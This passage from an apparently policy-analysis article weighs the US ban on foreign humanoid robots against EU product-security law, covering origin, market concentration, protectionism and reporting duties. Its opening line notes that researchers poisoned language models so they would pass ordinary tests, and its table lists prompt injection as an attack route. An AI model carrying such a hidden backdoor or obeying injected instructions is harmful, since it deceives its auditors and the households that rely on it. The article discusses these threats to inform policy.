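An audit would not fully resolve the concern either. Researchers at Binghamton University poisoned language models that would probably have passed ordinary tests. An audit also covers only the software that the auditors saw, and the maker can send a different version the next day.

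Alden adds that storing data in the United States would not be enough, because it would not stop a maker from switching robots off, withholding updates or steering them. He also argues for acting early, since replacing millions of robots later would cost far more than keeping them out now. The argument for acting early is persuasive if the danger is real, because few American homes have a humanoid yet and a household that has never owned one loses little if they are kept out.

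The number of robots under one authority also matters. If one government can give orders to the makers of most of a country's robots, a single order could affect nearly all of them in a day. Chinese companies have roughly 85% of the world market for humanoids, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*. This concentration is a better reason to care about where robots are made than the flaws the agencies cited, because it would apply even if Chinese robots were the best protected in the world.

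If the ban leaves American buyers with two or three domestic makers, an intruder who breaks into one of them could reach a third or half of the country's humanoids. A rule limiting how much of the market any one company or country may supply would address both dangers, but it would be very hard to enforce.

### Does origin predict security?

A robot's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it has ordinary security flaws. In 2017 the security firm IOActive tested over a dozen robots and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities (IOActive, 2026). The robots' makers included SoftBank of Japan, Universal Robots of Denmark, UBTECH of China and Rethink Robotics of the United States. The American Vision 60 has an unencrypted control link, and the American company SharkNinja left hundreds of thousands of vacuums accessible to strangers. Nobody has compared Chinese and American humanoids with the same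 tests, so one group may be worse on average, but security clearly varies widely within each country.

According to The Straits Times, government officials want to avoid another Volt Typhoon, a campaign revealed in 2023 in which hackers linked to the Chinese state hid behind privately owned routers. The US Justice Department said in 2024 that the vast majority of the routers in one network the hackers used were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Both companies are American, so neglected equipment was useful to the hackers even when it did not come from a Chinese brand.

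Outsiders who want to break into a robot look for security flaws, whoever made it, while a government can use a manufacturer's own remote access only if it controls that manufacturer. Knowing a robot's country of origin therefore helps a buyer judge the risk of government access, but is almost no help in judging the risk of a break-in. All publicly demonstrated attacks on humanoids have been break-ins by outsiders.

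#### Protectionism and the cost to research

Some critics call the ban "market protectionism", according to IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*. The rule's design partly supports them, since a test based on the cost of parts and an approval that depends on hiring plans are tools for building an industry. Alden, who favours the ban, openly describes it as both industrial policy and a security measure. Evan Beard, who stands to gain from the ban, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Demaitre that his company Standard Bots, which makes robots in New York, had urged the White House and Congress to take such a step.

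A measure meant to help domestic companies can also improve security. But the aim of helping those companies explains several features of this one that make little sense as security, such as treating a Swedish lawn mower and a Chinese humanoid alike while leaving the G1 on sale.

Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Demaitre that American researchers may lose access to cheap new platforms before a Western alternative exists. He points to the Chinese drone maker DJI, which still has no American mass-market rival after years of restrictions. China also makes over 90% of the rare-earth magnets used in motors, so an American humanoid would still depend on Chinese supplies. Alden considers the worry about research unfounded because of the import allowance. He is right for now, but he also supports reducing the allowance to 40, which would strengthen the objection.

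Liu reports that China's foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies and promised "necessary measures" in response. She said protectionism would only hurt American businesses and consumers. China has used similar reasoning itself. Reuters reported in 2021 that the Chinese military had banned Tesla cars from its compounds because of the cars' cameras. That ban was narrower than the American measure because it applied only to particular sites and did not stop Tesla from selling cars to everyone else.

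Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Liu that he expects a minimal overall effect on Chinese makers, because many of them already see Europe as their main destination. European rules may therefore matter more than American ones to the security of the robots that Chinese companies build next.

### European product law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It does not ask where a company makes its products. Under the adopted timetable, most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. A maker of humanoids will have to:

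- assess the security risks and sell the robot with no known exploitable flaws
- make the default settings secure and protect the robot against unauthorised access
- protect the integrity of commands, programs and stored data
- collect only the data that the robot needs for its purpose
- repair flaws without delay and provide security updates, normally for at least five years
- keep a list of the software components and give researchers a way to report flaws.

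The Act also covers the maker's cloud if the robot needs it for one of its functions. The ownership checks missing at Unitree, DJI and SharkNinja all belonged on servers, so a law covering only the robot itself would not have applied to those flaws.

Fines for breaking the main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher only for companies with turnover above €600 million, so the limit for most humanoid makers is €15 million. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which would probably worry a young company more than a fine.

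#### Reporting attacks

One duty starts earlier, on 11 September 2026. From then on, a maker that learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. This includes products sold before that date.

As far as anyone knows, the duty would not have covered UniPwn or UniBLEed, because it applies to real attacks, not researchers' demonstrations. Signs of an earlier break-in at Energize Lab, which makes the Eiliko toy, became public in October, a month after the duty began. If the signs are genuine and the company sells the toy in the EU, it may have had a day to tell the authorities.

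#### Old models and new units

The American exemption covers a robot model, so Unitree can go on building and selling G1s that match the one authorised before July 2026. The European exemption covers only individual robots already on the market, so a G1 that first enters the EU market in January 2028 has to meet the new requirements, even though the model dates from 2024. Unitree would therefore have to repair the controller's radio link, show that the link is an acceptable risk, or stop selling the G1 in Europe.

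For robots sold before December 2027, only the Act's duty to report attacks applies, unless someone substantially modifies them. But older EU requirements for internet-connected radio equipment, which took effect on 1 August 2025, already include the protection of personal data and networks. UniPwn became public seven weeks later, and no European regulator is publicly known to have acted against Unitree over it.

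Enforcement is likely to be the weakest part of the new Act as well. Most products fall into the default category, in which the maker assesses its own product and declares that it complies. Some products, such as general-purpose voice assistants for the home, face stricter procedures, but a humanoid may not count as a voice assistant because it does many other things. Self-assessment is cheap and lets small companies compete, but it relies on engineers to find flaws they missed when they built the product.

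#### The Machinery Regulation

A second law, the EU's Machinery Regulation, deals with physical harm. It was adopted in 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. Connecting a machine to another device must not create a hazard, and the control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. The machine must also record interventions in its safety software, which would help establish who was in control when a robot injured someone.

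An outside body must assess any machine that uses self-learning software for a safety function, such as detecting people in its path. A robot that uses a language model only to choose chores might not need this assessment, as long as a separate conventional system prevents collisions.

The regulation doesn't cover an intruder who only watches, because a stolen video feed doesn't make the machine dangerous. Each member state sets its own penalties. Makers will at first have no matching safety standard for walking robots, because it is not due until mid-2028.

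### Which routes each approach closes

| Route | US ban on new foreign models | EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth set-up or radio controller | Keeps out new foreign models, leaves the G1 on sale | Requires protection against unauthorised access |
| Maker's cloud without ownership checks | The same | Covers the cloud if the robot needs it to work |
| Telemetry | The same | Limits data to what the robot needs |
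| Tampered updates | The same, with no rule on signatures | Requires secure distribution |
| Human operators | No limit for American-made robots | Protects the connection, but not the household from an invited operator |
| Prompt injection | No limit for American-made robots | General duty to reduce the harm from attacks |
| Order from the maker's government | Keeps out new models without approval | No specific check before sale |

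The last row shows the main weakness of the European approach. The Act makes the maker responsible for protecting the robot, including by installing security updates automatically unless the owner opts out. If the maker is the threat, this strengthens the connection the owner should worry about. A robot with excellent encryption, signed updates and a well-guarded cloud could still do whatever its maker's government ordered.

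The Act requires authorities in the EU to consider non-technical factors as well as technical ones when they judge how serious a product's security risk is. These can include a foreign state's influence over the supplier. Authorities could use this provision against a particular robot after it goes on sale, but they would need political agreement and some evidence. European governments have found both difficult to obtain with Chinese telephone equipment.

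China also has general rules for connected products. Its Cybersecurity Law bars makers from installing malicious programs and requires them to fix flaws and inform users, and its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 limits what data companies may collect. As written, these duties resemble the European ones. UniPwn shows that they do not guarantee prompt repairs, since Unitree was subject to them and had still not fixed the flaw more than four months after the researchers first contacted it.

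An existing American rule on cars addresses remote access more directly than either the robot ban or the European Act. According to Sidley, the Commerce Department's rule for connected vehicles applies to companies with ties to China or Russia, and restricts software from model year 2027 and connectivity hardware from 2030. A similar rule for humanoids would depend on who writes the software, who runs the servers and who can sign an update. It would let in a Swedish lawn mower without requiring a factory plan, and stop an American-built robot that takes its instructions from Hangzhou. It would not make either machine well protected against a stranger nearby, so it would still need to be combined with security duties like Europe's.
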